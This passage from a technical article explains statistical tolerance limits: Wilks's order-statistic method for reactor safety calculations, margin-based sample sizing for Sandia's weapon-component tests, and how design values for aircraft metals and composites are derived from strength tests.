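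The measured limit adds a value in physical units. Suppose that the largest of 59 temperatures is 1,900 °F. If the regulator later lowers the limit from 2,200 to 2,000 °F, the analyst can make the 95/95 claim for the new limit without another run. A record of 59 passes at 2,200 °F would not support that claim. The analyst may also choose the limit after seeing the results, as long as it is above 1,900 °F. All such claims are true whenever the largest value is at or above the 95th percentile of the temperature distribution, which happens in 95.2% of samples.

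However, a wider margin between the largest value and the limit does not strengthen the claim. A largest temperature of 1,500 °F supports the same 95/95 claim at 2,200 °F as one of 2,199 °F. For the insulin pens, assuming a normal distribution allowed a large margin to support a claim of about 99.8% content. Wilks's method cannot do this because it makes no assumption about how quickly the distribution falls off beyond the data.

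### Using the second-largest value, or the third

The largest value is only one of the order statistics, which are the sample values sorted by size. The r-th largest value is at or above the percentile if at least r runs land there. For content P, this has probability

C = 1 − Σ (n choose i) (1 − P)ⁱ Pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r − 1

Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly i of the n runs land above the percentile. With r = 1 only the term Pⁿ remains, which gives Wilks's formula for the largest value. With r = 2 the formula becomes

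C = 1 − Pⁿ − n(1 − P)Pⁿ⁻¹

and the smallest n that gives 95/95 is 93. The third-largest value needs 124 runs. Nuclear engineers call r the order of the limit.

These higher orders are also equivalent to pass/fail tests. The second-largest of 93 temperatures is below the specification limit exactly when at most one run exceeds the limit, so the matching test allows one failure in 93 runs. Pál and Makai's tables show the equivalence. For 100 runs with one failure, their table for the "sign test", which counts the runs below a fixed limit, gives a content of 95.34% at 95% confidence. The order-statistic formula with r = 2 gives the same value.

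Higher orders require more runs, but they make a good design more likely to pass. The fourth column below gives the average limit when the output follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. Its values come from *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, an Idaho National Laboratory study by Hallee and Metzroth (2017). The last column follows from the binomial distribution and holds for any continuous output.

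| Value used as the 95/95 limit | Runs | Runs allowed above the specification limit | Average limit for a normal output | Probability of passing if the true content is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 0 | 2.313 | 55% |
| Second-largest | 93 | 1 | 2.115 | 76% |
| Third-largest | 124 | 2 | 2.034 | 87% |
| Fourth-largest | 153 | 3 | 1.989 | 93% |
| Fifth-largest | 181 | 4 | 1.954 | 96% |

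Hallee and Metzroth recommended the fourth order, with 153 runs, for a thermal analysis code at their laboratory. The resulting limit is still 21% too high on average. An older program used 1,200 runs and a fitted distribution, with an error of about 3%. They considered the extra conservatism acceptable because the fourth order needs only about an eighth as many runs.

### Two-sided limits and several outputs

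Some quantities have both a lower and an upper limit. The range from the smallest to the largest of n values is a two-sided tolerance interval, and it needs 93 runs for 95/95, the same number as a one-sided limit set at the second-largest value. The n values divide the population into n + 1 parts, with one below the smallest value, one above the largest and the rest between neighbouring values. Before the sample is drawn, the shares of the population in these parts all have the same distribution, and the combined share of two parts has the same distribution whichever two are chosen. Leaving out the lowest and highest parts therefore gives the same confidence as leaving out the top two. Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the manufacturer Bendix, gives the general rule that an interval from the r-th smallest to the s-th largest value needs as many observations as a one-sided limit of order r +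 s.

As with the milk containers, the ordinary two-sided interval controls only the total share of values outside it. An analyst needs 146 runs for the smallest value to fall below the 2.5th percentile and the largest above the 97.5th in 95% of samples.

A loss-of-coolant analysis also has several outputs, because regulators limit both the temperature and the oxidation of the cladding. The patent *Sequential embedding statistical analysis for multidimensional tolerance limits* traces the method for several outputs to a 1943 paper by Abraham Wald, which Guba, Makai and Pál reformulated in 2003. According to Shockling, best-estimate methods then moved towards order statistics.

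Pál and Makai describe the procedure for two upper limits. The analyst takes the highest temperature as the temperature limit, sets that run aside, and takes the highest oxidation among the remaining runs as the oxidation limit. The analyst then claims that at least 95% of all possible runs would fall below both limits. Each limit leaves out one part of the population, so two limits again need 93 runs, and three need 124. Two outputs that each have a lower and an upper limit need 153 runs.

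Counting passes here takes 34 fewer runs than computing a numerical limit for each output. If the specification limits for temperature and oxidation are fixed in advance, the analyst can define a pass as a run that meets both. Then 59 passes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of runs meet both limits.

The analyst must count failures across all outputs jointly, though. Pál and Makai simulated 100 runs with two weakly correlated outputs. Two runs exceeded the limit for the first output and two other runs exceeded the limit for the second, so four runs failed. At 95% confidence, each output taken separately meets its limit in at least 93.8% of runs, but the lower bound for meeting both limits is only 91.1%.

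Shockling measured the effect on real accident calculations, using a Westinghouse database of about 2,725 simulated accidents in plants of various designs. He treated the database as the whole population, so he knew its true percentiles, and drew 10,000 random samples of 59 runs. The highest temperature in the sample reached the database's 95th percentile in 94.9% of samples, and the highest oxidation reached its 95th percentile in 95.5%, but both did so in only 92.3%. Independent outputs would have given about 90.5%; the figure was higher because hot runs also tend to oxidise more. When he instead used the second-largest value of each output from samples of 124 runs, both values reached their 95th percentiles in 98.1% of samples.

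### How far the limits overshoot

In Hallee and Metzroth's comparison, the largest of 59 normal values averages 2.313, which is 41% above the true 95th percentile of 1.645. Their table places 2.313 at the "99.97th" percentile, but this must be a misprint, because 2.313 is at about the 98.96th percentile of a normal distribution and the 99.97th is at 3.43. The largest of 59 runs thus typically bounds about 99% of a normal population, although the analyst can claim only 95%.

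An analyst who knew that the output was normal could get a limit closer to the true percentile from the same 59 runs. The one-sided k-factor for 59 runs is about 2.02, so the normal-theory limit would also average about 2.02 and exceed the true percentile by 23%. Getting that close without the normal assumption would take between 124 and 153 runs. A normal-theory limit from only about 23 runs would average 2.31, the same as the largest of 59.

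However, the factor must be correct. In a footnote, Pál and Makai give a one-sided factor of 1.75 for 100 runs, where the noncentral t distribution gives 1.93. Their approximation allows for the error in the sample mean but applies that error in the favourable direction. With a factor of 1.75, the limit would reach the 95th percentile in only about three-quarters of samples.

The Westinghouse temperatures show a similar overshoot. Their true 95th percentile was 1,771 °F.

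| Runs in each sample | Value used as the limit | Average limit (°F) | Standard deviation of the limit (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 1,921 | 101 |
| 124 | Third-largest | 1,859 | 62 |
| 181 | Fifth-largest | 1,839 | 46 |

At every sample size, the limit was too low in about 5% of samples, but by less when the samples were larger. Shockling argues that operators and regulators should both prefer more runs. Operators want to avoid large overestimates that restrict how they run the plant, and regulators want the occasional underestimate to be small. In over 10% of his trials, however, the limit from a larger sample was higher than the one from 59 runs.

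Shockling reports that the temperatures are not normally distributed, but a normal curve with the same mean (1,392 °F) and standard deviation (230 °F) has a 95th percentile of 1,770 °F, almost exactly the true value. A normal-theory limit from 59 runs would have averaged about 1,856 °F, slightly lower than Wilks's limit from 124 runs. But it took thousands of runs to establish that the normal curve fits at this percentile, which an analyst with only 59 could not have known, and the curve may fit badly at the 99th.

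### Criticism and verification

In *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, Hessling (2016) mainly criticizes the overshoot and the scatter. He accepts that the method is simple and appears efficient, but argues that these advantages come with a large bias and a sampling uncertainty that can reach 100% of the estimate. He also puts the expected failure rate of the default method at up to 10%, rather than the 5% users expect.

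The figure of about 10% may come from adding two risks, a 5% chance that the limit falls below the 95th percentile and a chance of up to 5% that an outcome exceeds a limit that does reach it. If so, 10% is an upper bound, and the actual risk is well below it. When the limit is the largest of 59 independent runs, a further run has a 1 in 60 chance of exceeding it, because each of the 60 runs is equally likely to be the largest.

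Hessling's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Wilks's mathematics suits an inspector who knows nothing about a batch of parts except what the sample shows. Someone running a computer code knows the input distributions, having chosen them, and can run the code at any combination of inputs. Random sampling makes no use of this. Hessling proposes choosing the inputs systematically, which he calls deterministic sampling, and claims that this is more accurate and takes fewer runs.

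Porter (2019), at Sandia National Laboratories, checked whether the stated confidence holds. In *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, Porter derives the formula, verifies it analytically and statistically, and discusses when an analyst might need a higher order.

Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, tested Wilks' method with TRACE, the US nuclear regulator's code. They simulated a Swedish experiment in which water was sprayed onto a bundle of electrically heated rods, and varied 31 inputs at random. They made 1,000 runs with uniform input distributions and 1,000 with normal ones, then drew 1,000 samples of 59 temperatures from each set. The highest temperature in the sample reached the 95th percentile in 949 samples from the uniform set and 948 from the normal set. The theory predicts about 951, and chance alone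 would typically shift the count by about seven.

These checks are consistent with Hessling on bias and scatter, because a limit can reach the percentile in 95% of samples and still be far too high in most of them. How much this matters depends on the margin. Mui and Kozlowski see no benefit in higher orders for licensing, since the most extreme value is enough to show that a plant meets the limit. That is reasonable for the Westinghouse plants, where the specification limit of 2,200 °F is almost three standard deviations above the average 59-run limit. But a design with 99% of its results below the specification limit would fail almost half the time with 59 runs, which is a good reason to use 153.

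### The code and the reactor

All these limits bound the code's results, and a real reactor may behave differently. In the spray experiment, TRACE predicted temperatures about 70 °C higher on average than the experimenters measured, an error on the safe side. Regulators expect errors in this direction, and analysts build some in on purpose.

Shockling added errors to the Westinghouse results to see how they affected the confidence. Random errors with a standard deviation of 80 °F spread out the temperatures, which raised the limits and increased the confidence at 59 runs from 94.9% to 96.9%. When the code's results were 30 °F too high and had a random error of 30 °F, the confidence rose to 97.8% with 59 runs and 99.0% with 181.

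If the code instead read 80 °F too low, the limits would reach the reactor's true 95th percentile less often, and more runs would make this worse. Assuming that the limits scatter roughly normally, with the averages and standard deviations that Shockling found, the largest of 59 runs would reach it in about three-quarters of analyses. The fifth-largest of 181 would do so in only about 40%, because it tends to exceed the code's own 95th percentile by less, which leaves less room for the error. As with a balance that reads high, the statistical confidence covers only sampling error.

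### Adding runs after a bad result

The maximum of a small sample varies so much that an analyst may be tempted to draw another sample. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, drew 58 values from a skewed distribution with a 95th percentile of 27.7, and the largest was 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of 58. The maxima of these samples ranged from 22.6 to 132, and 224 were above 45. In general, a second sample of the same size has an even chance of a higher maximum than the first.

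Pál and Makai call this a weakness of the 95/95 method, but a tolerance limit is meant to bound 95% of individual runs, not the maximum of another sample. In their experiment, 949 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded the true 95th percentile, as the theory predicts. The sign test, which they prefer, would not remove the variation either, since repeating the count can also turn a pass into a failure.

The variation does become a problem when the analyst decides how many runs to make after seeing the results. Suppose one of 59 runs exceeds 2,200 °F. The analyst makes 34 more, none of which exceeds it, and reports the second-largest of the 93 values as a 95/95 limit. The formula for 93 runs is valid only if the analyst would have used the second-largest value whatever the first 59 runs showed. But if the first 59 had all been below 2,200 °F, the analyst would have stopped and claimed a pass. The design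 therefore had two chances to pass, and each adds to the risk of a false claim.

If the true content is just under 95%, every pass is a mistake. The first 59 runs have a 4.8% chance of passing. Adding 34 runs after a single failure allows another mistaken pass. The chance of exactly one failure in the first 59 runs and none in the next 34 is 2.6%, so the total risk is 7.5%. Being prepared to continue to 124 runs and the third-largest value raises the risk to 9.3%. Going on to 153 runs raises it to 10.6%, so the real confidence is below 90%, although the formula gives 95% at each step. Discarding a bad set of 59 and drawing a fresh one is about as harmful, with a total risk of 9.5% after a single repeat.

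Adding runs is safe if the analyst keeps using the largest value of all the runs, because extra runs can never lower it. But this doesn't help if the largest value is already too high. The analyst can instead plan a second stage in advance. For example, the analyst could make 66 runs and claim a pass if none exceeds the limit. If exactly one does, the analyst would make 39 more and claim a pass if none of those exceeds it. The total risk of a false claim is then just under 5%. This plan takes 66 runs instead of 59 at the first stage, and 105 in total instead of 93 if the second stage is needed.

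## Weapon components: margin and sample size

Engineers who test nuclear-weapon components often can't add units the way reactor analysts can add computer runs, because hardware, test equipment and money are limited. Before they start, they need to know how likely a small sample is to support the claim they want to make. Newcomer and Freeland (2013), at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, set out a method for this in *A Margin Based Approach to Determining Sample Sizes via Tolerance Bounds*.

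Since 2003, the annual assessment of the US stockpile has used measured data as well as pass/fail results, mainly because components age. A component whose output is far inside its requirement can drift for years before it fails, but one close to the limit has little room to drift. Pass/fail results don't show this difference until a component fails.

### The older rule

Sandia's engineers used to judge a component by the distance between its sample mean and the requirement, divided by the sample standard deviation. This ratio is the actual k in the injector standard. They wanted it to be at least 2.576, because a normal population whose mean is 2.576 standard deviations inside the limit has 0.5% of its units beyond the limit.

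The 0.5% figure was an engineering judgement. A defect of that size was large enough to affect a weapon's reliability target, yet testers could look for it with a reasonable number of units. The figure was stricter than the reliability target for the whole system because a system can contain several such defects, and one set of tests might not find them all.

The observed ratio varies from sample to sample, so the engineers required its lower confidence bound to reach 2.576. They used the approximation

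lower bound = k_act × (1 − z/√(2(n − 1)))

where z is a percentile of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the observed ratio is 4. With 10 units the multiplier is 0.53 and the lower bound is about 2.1, so the component misses the requirement. With 30 units the multiplier is 0.74, and the lower bound of about 3.0 meets it.

Those multipliers correspond to a z of about 2, which suits a two-sided 95% interval but is stricter than a one-sided 95% bound requires. The noncentral t distribution gives exact one-sided bounds of 2.34 for 10 units and 3.07 for 30, which lead to the same decisions.

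Sandia also used the rule to plan sample sizes, with a best guess in place of the observed ratio. For a guess of 4, the lower bound first reaches 2.576 at 17 units. But even if the guess is right, the observed ratio will be below 4 in almost half of samples that size, so a plan made this way gives a good component only slightly better than even odds of passing.

Newcomer and Freeland also objected that the ratio translates into a proportion of failures only if the population is normal, and that it has no engineering units. The lack of units caused confusion when Sandia worked with the weapons programme's physics laboratories, which divided a margin by an uncertainty in engineering units and regarded a result of one or more as sufficient. On Sandia's scale, a ratio of one meant that only 84% of the population met the requirement.

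### Comparing a tolerance limit with the requirement

The replacement, proposed in *A New Approach to Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties* (Newcomer, 2012), measures the margin from a percentile instead of the mean. For an upper requirement and a content of 99%, the margin is the distance from the 99th percentile up to the requirement. The uncertainty is the distance from the estimated percentile up to its 95% confidence bound, which is the 95/99 tolerance limit. The component passes if the margin is larger than the uncertainty, that is, if the tolerance limit is below the requirement.

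For normal data, this method is equivalent to comparing the old ratio with the right k-factor as the minimum. The new method's advantages are that engineers can discuss the result in volts or milliseconds and that it extends to other distributions.

Newcomer and Freeland then asked how many units a component with a real margin needs to have a good chance of passing. They answered by simulation:

1. Choose a sample size and a margin between the true 99th percentile and the requirement.
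2. Draw a sample of that size from a normal distribution and compute its tolerance limit.
3. Record whether the limit lies inside the requirement.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count the proportion of passes.

They recommend the smallest sample that passes at least 80% of the time. The table shows their results for a 95/99 claim and adds the matching distance from the mean.

| Margin beyond the 99th percentile (standard deviations) | Distance from mean to requirement (standard deviations) | Units needed |
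|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 110 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 4.3 | 13 |
| 3.0 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 5.0 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 6.5 | 8.8 | 4 |

A success-run test for the same claim needs 299 units in every row.

In one of Newcomer and Freeland's examples, the factory had measured all 150 units of a component during production. The mean was 4.065, the standard deviation was 0.726, and the requirement was an upper limit of 7.1. Engineers now want to test a few units to see whether 99% still meet the requirement. Newcomer and Freeland estimate the 99th percentile as 5.59, the average of the two largest values. The margin between that estimate and the limit is about 1.5, or roughly two standard deviations, so they recommend testing 13 units.

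The two largest of 150 values give only a rough estimate of the 99th percentile. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has its 99th percentile at 5.75, which reduces the margin to 1.86 standard deviations. With that margin, the probability of passing with 13 units is 78%, just under the target, so the engineers would need 14.

The same curves show how having too few units lowers the chance of passing. If the margin is 1.5 standard deviations, which calls for 19 units, but only seven are available, the component has a 33% chance of passing. Newcomer and Freeland describe this as the difference between knowing that a component performs well and demonstrating it. An engineer may have good reason to believe that the component meets the requirement and still expect it to fail the test.

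### The exact probability of passing

For a normal population, the simulation is unnecessary, because the probability of passing follows from the same ratio as the one-sided k-factor. Let the population have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let D be the true distance from the mean to the upper limit U in standard deviations:

D = (U − μ)/σ

The sample passes if x̄ + ks ≤ U, or equivalently if (U − x̄)/s ≥ k. Multiplying both sides by √n, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σ, gives

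(Z + D√n) / (s/σ) ≥ k√n

where Z = √n(μ − x̄)/σ is again the scaled error of the sample mean, a standard normal variable. The ratio on the left follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a shift of D√n. Therefore

probability of passing = Pr(T ≥ k√n)

where T has that distribution. Scholz (2008), in *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution*, shows that many calculations with a single normal sample reduce to this form, including percentile bounds and acceptance plans.

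The formula depends on the population only through D. As D grows, the distribution of T shifts right and the component passes more often. For the 13 units in Sandia's example, with the requirement two standard deviations beyond the 99th percentile, the formula gives an 82.7% probability of passing, and the simulation gave 82.4%.

If the population only just meets the requirement, D equals z_P, the percentile used to calculate the k-factor. T then has the same distribution used to calculate k, so it reaches k√n with probability 1 − C. A population with exactly 95% content therefore passes a 95/95 test 5% of the time, regardless of sample size.

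In *Tolerance Limits and Variables Sampling Plans*, a report for the US Navy, King and Smith (1979) drew attention to the margin a product needs to pass a tolerance-limit test. The Navy wanted an oil–water separator whose discharge would contain less than 15 parts per million of oil 85% of the time, with 95% confidence. A separator that met the 85% figure exactly would fail the test 95% of the time. The manufacturer therefore has to build one considerably better than the stated requirement, and the probability of passing shows how much better.

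Software finds a sample size by trying one value of n after another. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Normal Data*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, describes a search that starts at two units. At each n, the program computes the k-factor needed for the claim. It also computes the value that the observed ratio would reach with the desired probability if the population were as good as the planner expects. The search stops when this value is at least as large as the k-factor.

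### Counting and measuring at equal risk

Comparing the sample sizes of two tests is fair only if both have the same limit on the risk of a false claim and a good population is equally likely to pass either. With the 59-unit success-run test and a normal-theory test of any size, the risk of a false 95/95 claim is at most 5%. A fair comparison also requires equal probabilities of passing for some population in which more than 95% of units meet the requirement.

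| True failure rate | Distance from mean to limit (standard deviations) | 59 counted units pass | 20 measured units pass | Measured units needed to pass as often as 59 counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.8% | 5.0% | any number |
| 1% | 2.33 | 55.3% | 47.3% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 20 |

At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 20 measured units is as likely to pass as 59 units tested pass/fail, while a sample of 19 would pass only 93.2% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, the engineer needs to measure 25 units to match the pass/fail test. The usual claim that measuring takes a third of the units is therefore about right at the lower failure rate but somewhat overstates the savings at the higher one.

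With a failure rate of 1%, neither sample has a good chance of passing. To reach Sandia's 80% chance, a pass/fail test would need 124 units, with up to two failures allowed. A test using measured data would need about 43 units, again about a third as many.

These comparisons assume a normal distribution to convert a failure rate into a distance between the mean and the limit. An engineer who knows that distance can use it directly. The next table shows how large it must be for a measured sample to have the same 94.3% chance of passing a 95/95 test.

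| Measured units | k-factor | Distance needed from mean to limit (standard deviations) | Failure rate at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 6.45 | 1 in 18 billion |
| 10 | 2.91 | 4.04 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 3.08 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 2.22 | 2.75 | 0.3% |
| 59 | 2.03 | 2.38 | 0.9% |

Five units are enough if the limit is about six and a half standard deviations from the mean, or 5.2 if the engineer accepts an 80% chance of passing. In a normal distribution, the larger distance corresponds to a failure rate of 1 in 18 billion, but engineers should not assume a real component is that reliable. Passing the test supports only the claim that at least 95% of units meet the limit.

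The minimum number of measured units therefore depends on the margin, whereas pass/fail testing has a fixed minimum of 59. With a generous margin, a handful of measured units can replace those 59. As the true content approaches 95%, any test needs a very large sample to have a good chance of passing.

The last row compares the two methods at the same sample size of 59 units. A component with a failure rate of 0.9% is as likely to pass the test based on measurements as a component with a failure rate of 0.1% is to pass the pass/fail test. An engineer who already has 59 units can therefore use measurement to make a good product more likely to pass, rather than to reduce the sample size.

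Making the product less variable can also reduce the number of units that need to be measured. *A Tolerance Interval Approach to QMU*, Newcomer's slides on the Sandia method, lists tighter control of manufacturing as one way to improve the result, as long as it does not shift the mean. By the figures above, cutting the standard deviation by about a quarter increases a distance of 3.08 standard deviations to 4.04, which reduces the required sample from 20 units to 10.

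Some weapon components have no obvious quantity to measure. An explosive device either fires at a given stimulus or does not, so a test shows only whether that unit's threshold was above or below the stimulus. Robertson and Thomas (2013), in *Construction and Use of Tolerance Bounds Based on Binary Data*, point out that each test gives less information than a measurement would, so Sandia must test more units. Testers can recover some of that information by varying the stimulus from unit to unit and fitting a distribution of thresholds, but the result then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, and statistical tests of that shape have little power.

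Robertson and Thomas suggest also recording how long each device takes to fire. In their example, devices must fire within 10 milliseconds. They fit a curve of firing time against current and place a tolerance limit above it. The limit falls to 10 milliseconds at about 3.3 amperes, so at that current they can claim with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of devices would take longer. This method again uses a measured quantity, and it assumes that the curve has the right form and that firing times are normally distributed around it.

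### When the margin is a guess

The weakness of margin-based planning is that the engineer has to guess the margin before testing. A wrong guess changes the chance that a good component passes, but it does not weaken the confidence in a claim, because the k-factor does not depend on the guess.

The chance of passing can change a lot if the true standard deviation differs from the one the engineer assumed. Under the 13-unit plan, a component has an 83% chance of passing when the requirement is 4.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than assumed, the requirement is only 3.46 standard deviations above the mean and the chance drops to 45%. The component's failure rate is still only about 0.03%, far better than the 1% allowed, so a failed test would be due more to the plan than to the component.

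The success-run test's probability of passing is also unknown in advance, but its sample size does not depend on a guess. With 299 units and a failure rate of 0.03%, the test would pass about 92% of the time.

Newcomer and Freeland suggest guessing cautiously when information is limited. In their second example, the factory had measured only 40 units, with a mean of 1.995 and a standard deviation of 0.54. A fitted normal curve puts the 99th percentile at about 3.25. They instead use the 90/99 tolerance limit of 3.5 as their guess, which is 1.1, or about two standard deviations, below the requirement of 4.6. The plan again calls for 13 units, but it now allows for some error in the guess.

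Another example has no measurements, only a designed operating range from 3.25 to 6.25. The range is assumed to span six standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.5, and the 99th percentile is placed at the top of the range. In a normal population centred on the range, the 99th percentile would be lower, at about 5.91, so placing it at 6.25 is cautious if the component behaves as designed. It offers no protection if production varies more than the designers intended.

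The assumed mean can matter even more than the assumed spread. Chiang and Hsiao (2021), in *Tolerance interval testing for assessing accuracy and precision simultaneously*, derive the probability of passing for two-sided intervals and apply it to a laboratory method for measuring drug content. Nine measurements had a mean of 992.81 milligrams per gram and a standard deviation of 4.44. With acceptance limits of 990 and 1,010, Chiang and Hsiao calculate that a new 90/90 test needs 43 measurements to have an 80% chance of passing.

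That figure is correct only if the true mean is 1,000, the middle of the range. If the true mean were 992.81, as estimated from the nine measurements, about 26% of results would fall below 990. The method would then fail the 90% content requirement, and no number of measurements would give it a good chance of passing.

When engineers know nothing about the distribution, Newcomer and Freeland advise starting with at least 30 units. This number comes from how precisely a sample estimates the standard deviation. With 30 units from a normal population, the sample standard deviation falls within about 26% of the true value 95% of the time. With 10 units, it can be off by about 45%. Even with 30 units, the error can therefore be as large as the one that cut the chance of passing from 83% to 45%.

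Thirty units may also be enough to support the claim itself. With that sample size, a 95/99 test has an 80% chance of passing if the requirement is about 1.1 standard deviations beyond the 99th percentile.

Newcomer and Freeland also allow for using a smaller pilot sample to decide whether more units are needed. The safest course is to use the pilot only for planning and to base the claim on new units. Adding units to a failed pilot and testing again would raise the risk of a false claim above 5%, as adding runs does for the reactor.

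## Aircraft materials: when the normal assumption fails

Most of Sandia's sample-size tables assume normally distributed data. Aircraft designers need similar limits for the strength of metals and composites (fibres set in resin), but the handbooks they use do not assume a normal distribution.

A designer needs a strength that nearly every piece of a material will exceed. To find it, engineers break specimens and compute a lower tolerance limit from the results. The A-basis value is a 95/99 limit, so with 95% confidence at least 99% of specimens are stronger. The B-basis value is a 95/90 limit. The tolerance limit becomes the design value, so there is no preset specification limit for specimens to pass or fail.

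For metals, designers use the *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, which the US aviation regulator, the Department of Defense and NASA all recognise (SAE International, 2014). For composites, they use the *Composite Materials Handbook* (CMH-17), which replaced the military handbook MIL-HDBK-17. The current edition of its guidelines volume was published in 2022.

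The *Statistical Methods* chapter of MIL-HDBK-17, the 2002 military edition, gives an example with five specimens of one composite. Their strengths were 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch), with a mean of 232.6 and a standard deviation of 11.13. The k-factor for a 95/90 limit from five specimens is 3.407, which gives a B-basis value of 195 ksi. According to the chapter, another five specimens of the same material could give a value anywhere from 180 to 220 ksi.

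The strongest specimen causes much of the gap between the mean and the limit. Without it, the other four give a B-basis value of about 216. A strong specimen can lower the limit because it raises the standard deviation, and the normal curve applies that extra spread to the weak side too. The chapter's outlier test would flag its value of 252, which lies 1.74 standard deviations from the mean, above the critical value of 1.715 for five specimens. Under the chapter's rules, engineers may not drop the value for that reason alone. They must look for a cause, such as a recording error or a defective specimen, and keep the value if they find none.

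### From broken specimens to a design value

The 2002 edition set out these steps:

1. Screen each batch for outliers.
2. Test whether the batches could all come from one population.
3. If so, pool them and screen for outliers again.
4. Test the fit of a Weibull distribution, then a normal, then a lognormal. Use the first that the test does not reject at the 5% level.
5. If the test rejects all three, use a distribution-free limit.

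If the batches differ at step 2, the engineer instead uses an analysis of variance, which separately estimates the variation between batches and within them. A 2017 Wichita State University report on a composite material lists similar checks for outliers, differences between batches and the shape of the distribution.

The weakest of 29 specimens can serve as a B-basis value, and the weakest of 299 as an A-basis value, by the Wilks argument used for reactor calculations. For smaller samples, MIL-HDBK-17 includes the Hanson–Koopmans method, which extrapolates below the weakest specimen using the ratio of its strength to that of a stronger one. The method is not fully distribution-free, because it requires the logarithm of the cumulative distribution to be concave. Many distributions meet this condition, but those with lower tails that thin out more slowly than an exponential curve do not.

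For metals, MMPDS's *Adding an Alloy* (2015) lists a minimum of 100 tensile tests for A-basis and B-basis values, from ten heats (separate melts of the alloy) and ten lots. The minimum rises to 299 for a distribution-free analysis. MMPDS's *Statistical Property Analysis Overview* (2015) states that "materials are not normally distributed" and that 100 observations are needed to determine the skewness well enough for an A-basis value from a Weibull distribution or one from the Pearson family, which has adjustable skewness. These requirements may change, since the agenda in the MMPDS (2026) minutes includes a test matrix and a table of data requirements.

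The sample of 100 is again about a third of 299, but for a different reason. For the weapon components, a normal-theory test needed roughly a third of the sample at equal risk. Here, most of the 100 specimens are used to learn the shape of the distribution. The skewness of a normal sample of 30 has a standard error of about 0.43, so it can be off by 0.8. With 100 specimens, the standard error is 0.24. A Weibull distribution whose standard deviation is 10% of its mean has a skewness of about −0.7, which 30 specimens might not distinguish from zero.

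In MMPDS, an A-basis value is the lower of the calculated 95/99 limit and the minimum in the material's specification. B-basis values have no such cap. The handbook also publishes S-basis values, which are the specification minimums. *Adding an Alloy* gives three heats and 30 tests as the basis for S-basis values.

### Mixed batches

If batches differ, specimens from the same batch resemble each other and carry less information than their number suggests. MIL-HDBK-17 gives a formula for the number of specimens needed to match the reproducibility of n independent ones:

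n × [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Here J is the number of specimens per batch and ρ is the correlation between specimens from the same batch. If half the variance is between batches, ρ is 0.5. Thirty specimens from three batches of ten then give about as much information as five or six independent specimens (30/5.5). The B-basis k-factor is 1.78 for 30 specimens but 3.41 for five, so an engineer who pooled the batches and used 1.78 could calculate a strength much too high for future batches.

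The test in step 2 should prevent this, but it can miss sizeable differences. The handbook uses a k-sample Anderson–Darling test, which compares the distributions of the batches without assuming normality. Its chance of detecting a difference is hard to calculate, but for normal data the F-test, which compares batch means, gives an idea. With six specimens from each of three batches, an F-test at the 5% level detects a difference only 26% of the time if the standard deviation between batches is half that within a batch, and only 60% of the time if the two are equal. With ten specimens from each of ten batches, as in the minimum for metals, it would detect the smaller difference about 80% of the time.

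MIL-HDBK-17 therefore recommends spreading a fixed number of specimens over as many batches as possible, although a new batch costs much more than a few extra specimens. In its example, an engineer wants an A-basis value that is as reproducible as a B-basis value from five independent specimens. The A-basis value's stricter content requirement triples the number of specimens to 15. If the engineer tests three specimens per batch and the correlation within a batch is 0.5, the number doubles to 30, from ten batches.

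### Testing the shape

The Anderson–Darling test of fit compares two cumulative curves. Fₙ(x) is the proportion of the sample at or below x, and F(x) is the proportion that the fitted distribution predicts. As Scholz explains, the test adds up the squared differences between them and gives extra weight to the tails:

A² = n ∫ [Fₙ(x) − F(x)]² / (F(x)[1 − F(x)]) dF(x)

The denominator is 0.25 at the median and 0.0099 at the 1st percentile, so a gap of a given size counts about 25 times as much at the 1st percentile. The engineer rejects the distribution if A² is large.

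A curve whose mean and standard deviation are estimated from the sample follows the data more closely than the true curve would, so A² tends to be smaller and the critical value has to allow for this. The cmstatr software manual, *Statistical Methods for Composite Material Data*, describes corrections that depend on the sample size and distribution type.

The Shapiro–Wilk test, another common choice, applies only to normality. It sorts the values and checks whether their spacing matches that of a normal sample:

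W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

In the numerator, x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and the weights aᵢ come from the expected positions and covariances of sorted normal values. The denominator measures the spread about the mean. W is close to 1 for normal data, and a low value is evidence against normality.

Neither test can detect much in a small sample. Suppose the measurements follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric like the normal but has heavier tails. The chance of detecting this has a ceiling that no test can exceed. Let ρ now stand for the overlap between the two density curves, calculated as the integral of the square root of their product. For a t and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, ρ is 0.993. If a test wrongly rejects normal data with probability a and correctly rejects the t distribution with probability d, then

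√(ad) + √((1 − a)(1 − d)) ≥ ρⁿ

because reducing n measurements to a single verdict can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart. With a set at 5%, the formula gives these limits:

| Specimens | Highest possible chance of detecting the t distribution |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 30 | 57% |
| 100 | 92% |

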